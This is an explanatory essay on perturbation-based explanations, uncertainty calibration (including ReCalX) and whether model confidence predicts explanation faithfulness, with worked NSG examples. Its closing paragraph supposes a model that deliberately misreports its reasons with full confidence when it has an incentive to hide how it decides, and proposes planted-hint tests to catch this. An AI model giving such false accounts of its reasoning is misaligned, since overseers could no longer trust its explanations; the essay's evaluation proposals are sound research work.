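Methods such as LIME query the model on hundreds of altered inputs, so they depend on the model's probabilities for inputs it was never trained on. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that these probabilities are often badly calibrated. They argue that recalibrating the probabilities should improve the explanations.

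Their main theorem concerns how much a set of features helps the model predict the right answer. The researchers hide all the other features, measure the log loss and compare it with the loss when every feature is hidden. The improvement equals

baseline bias + information about the right answer − calibration error

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the true class frequencies when all features are hidden. The second is the amount of information the model's output gives about the right answer, and recalibration with a strictly increasing function doesn't change it. The third is the calibration error when only the chosen features are visible. Poor calibration on altered inputs therefore makes useful features look less useful.

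Ordinary recalibration doesn't solve this problem because it uses only complete inputs. Suppose a model with two options has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on complete images. When the centre of each image is hidden, its confidence stays at 90% but its accuracy falls to 60%. The right temperature is 1 for the complete images and about 5.4 for the altered ones. The researchers' method, ReCalX, therefore fits a separate temperature for each level of alteration, such as when 0% to 10% of the features are hidden. In their experiments, this reduced calibration error on altered inputs and made explanations more stable and better at finding the features that matter for accuracy.

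Whether ReCalX makes explanations more faithful depends on what they are supposed to explain. In the example, hiding the centre of the image leaves the original model's confidence at 90%, so an explanation based on the original probabilities gives the centre an importance of zero. After ReCalX, hiding the centre lowers confidence from 90% to 60%, so its importance is 0.30. The 0.30 better reflects how much evidence about the right answer was lost, but the zero accurately describes the original model, which was just as confident without the centre.

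A second theorem in the paper concerns explanations of individual predictions, but it gives no useful guarantee. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

For 95% certainty, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values calculated from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference is at most 4 anyway. The second term also doesn't depend on how good the calibration is.

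The experiments are therefore better evidence than this theorem, but they don't test faithfulness directly either. An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), measured whether explanations agreed with people and located the right object in an image. A model can recognise a boat from the water around it, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the water and score badly on both measures.

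### Why neither property implies the other

Explanation faithfulness depends only on the model's own behaviour, whereas calibration and discrimination also depend on the right answer. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two such properties, consistency and sufficiency. An explanation method is consistent if inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. It is sufficient if a reason given for one prediction leads to the same prediction wherever that reason applies. For example, if a model labels a picture "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should label every picture with a zebra "savannah", including pictures taken in a zoo.

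A model can give faithful explanations and still have bad confidence. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for every patient over 60 and for nobody else. Its explanation is always the patient's age, which is completely faithful, and anyone who reads it can predict all the model's other answers. But the model is right only 60% of the time and always gives 99% confidence, so its confidence has an ECE of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.5.

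A model's confidence can be good even when its explanations are unfaithful. Suppose another model uses the result of an exercise test when the notes include one and the patient's sex when they don't. With the test, it is right 90% of the time and its confidence is 0.90. Without the test, it is right 60% of the time and its confidence is 0.60. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and ranks the more reliable answers first. But its explanations always cite the patient's cholesterol, which it never uses. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.80 would remove the less accurate answers, but every remaining explanation would still be unfaithful.

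These cases show only that confidence and faithfulness are not logically connected. The two could still be correlated in real models, for instance because clear inputs are easier both to answer consistently and to explain. But that correlation may not hold on new data because, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, faithfulness depends on which inputs a system receives. An explanation of an animal classifier can safely ignore marsupials if the classifier is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia.

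### A direct test

The most direct way to test whether confidence can be used to select faithful explanations is to replace the error rate in a risk-coverage curve with a measure of faithfulness such as NSG, calculated over the accepted answers at each level of coverage. If confidence predicts faithfulness, NSG should be highest at low coverage and fall as the system accepts less confident answers. If the two are unrelated, the curve should be roughly flat.

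For example, suppose an evaluator prepares ten related questions for each of the ten answers in the running example and counts how many a predictor gets right. The answers are in order of confidence under signal B:

| Answer | Grade | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | right | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | right | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | right | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | wrong | 7 | 10 |
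| 6 | right | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | right | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | wrong | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | wrong | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | wrong | 7 | 9 |

At 40% coverage, the predictor gets 28 of 40 related questions right without explanations and 31 with them, so NSG is 3/12 = 0.25. Here are three points on the curve, with the selective risk for comparison:

| Coverage | Selective risk | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.45 |
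| 100% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Signal B works well for selecting right answers, but in this example the answers it favors have the least informative explanations. If a developer used it to decide which explanations to show, the system would become more accurate but its explanations would get worse.

Adding up the counts before dividing, as here, is best because NSG for a single answer is undefined if the predictor gets every related question right without the explanation. The evaluator can also plot the share of accepted explanations that mislead every predictor, since the average can be good even when a few explanations are very misleading.

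The pooled results from Mayne and colleagues give a rough version of this curve. Accepting only HIGH answers gives a coverage of 40% and an NSG of 0.37. Adding MEDIUM answers raises coverage to 98% and lowers NSG to 0.34, and adding LOW answers leaves NSG at 0.34. Withholding 60% of explanations would therefore raise the average NSG only slightly. The curve would probably be steeper for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, where NSG differed more between HIGH and MEDIUM answers.

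A finer confidence signal, such as token probabilities or agreement among many samples, might predict faithfulness better than stated confidence does. Agreement would be especially worth testing because it measures how consistently the model answers, and that consistency also limits how well anyone can predict the model's answers. A steeper curve for agreement than for stated confidence would suggest that predictability explains much of the link between confidence and faithfulness.

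The evaluator should draw a separate curve for each model and dataset, so that differences between datasets aren't mistaken for an effect of confidence. It would be useful to draw a second curve using explanations from another model that gave the same answer. If both curves fall by the same amount as coverage rises, the model is more confident on cases that are easy to explain. If the gap between them is largest at high confidence, the model's explanations contain more information about its own reasons when it is confident.

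Detecting differences this small takes a lot of data. Suppose an explanation changes a prediction from wrong to right in 20% of cases and from right to wrong in 9%, for an average gain of 0.11. To distinguish gains of 0.119 and 0.102 with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 7,400 independent explanations at each level. Five predictors' results for the same explanation aren't independent, so bootstrap samples should keep them together.

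Even a steep curve might not apply when a model has an incentive to hide how it decides. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether the results predict faithfulness when such an incentive exists. A model that deliberately gives a false reason could state it with full confidence. For those cases, the evaluator needs a test in which the true reason is known and the model has an incentive to omit it, such as a test with a planted hint that the model isn't supposed to use.
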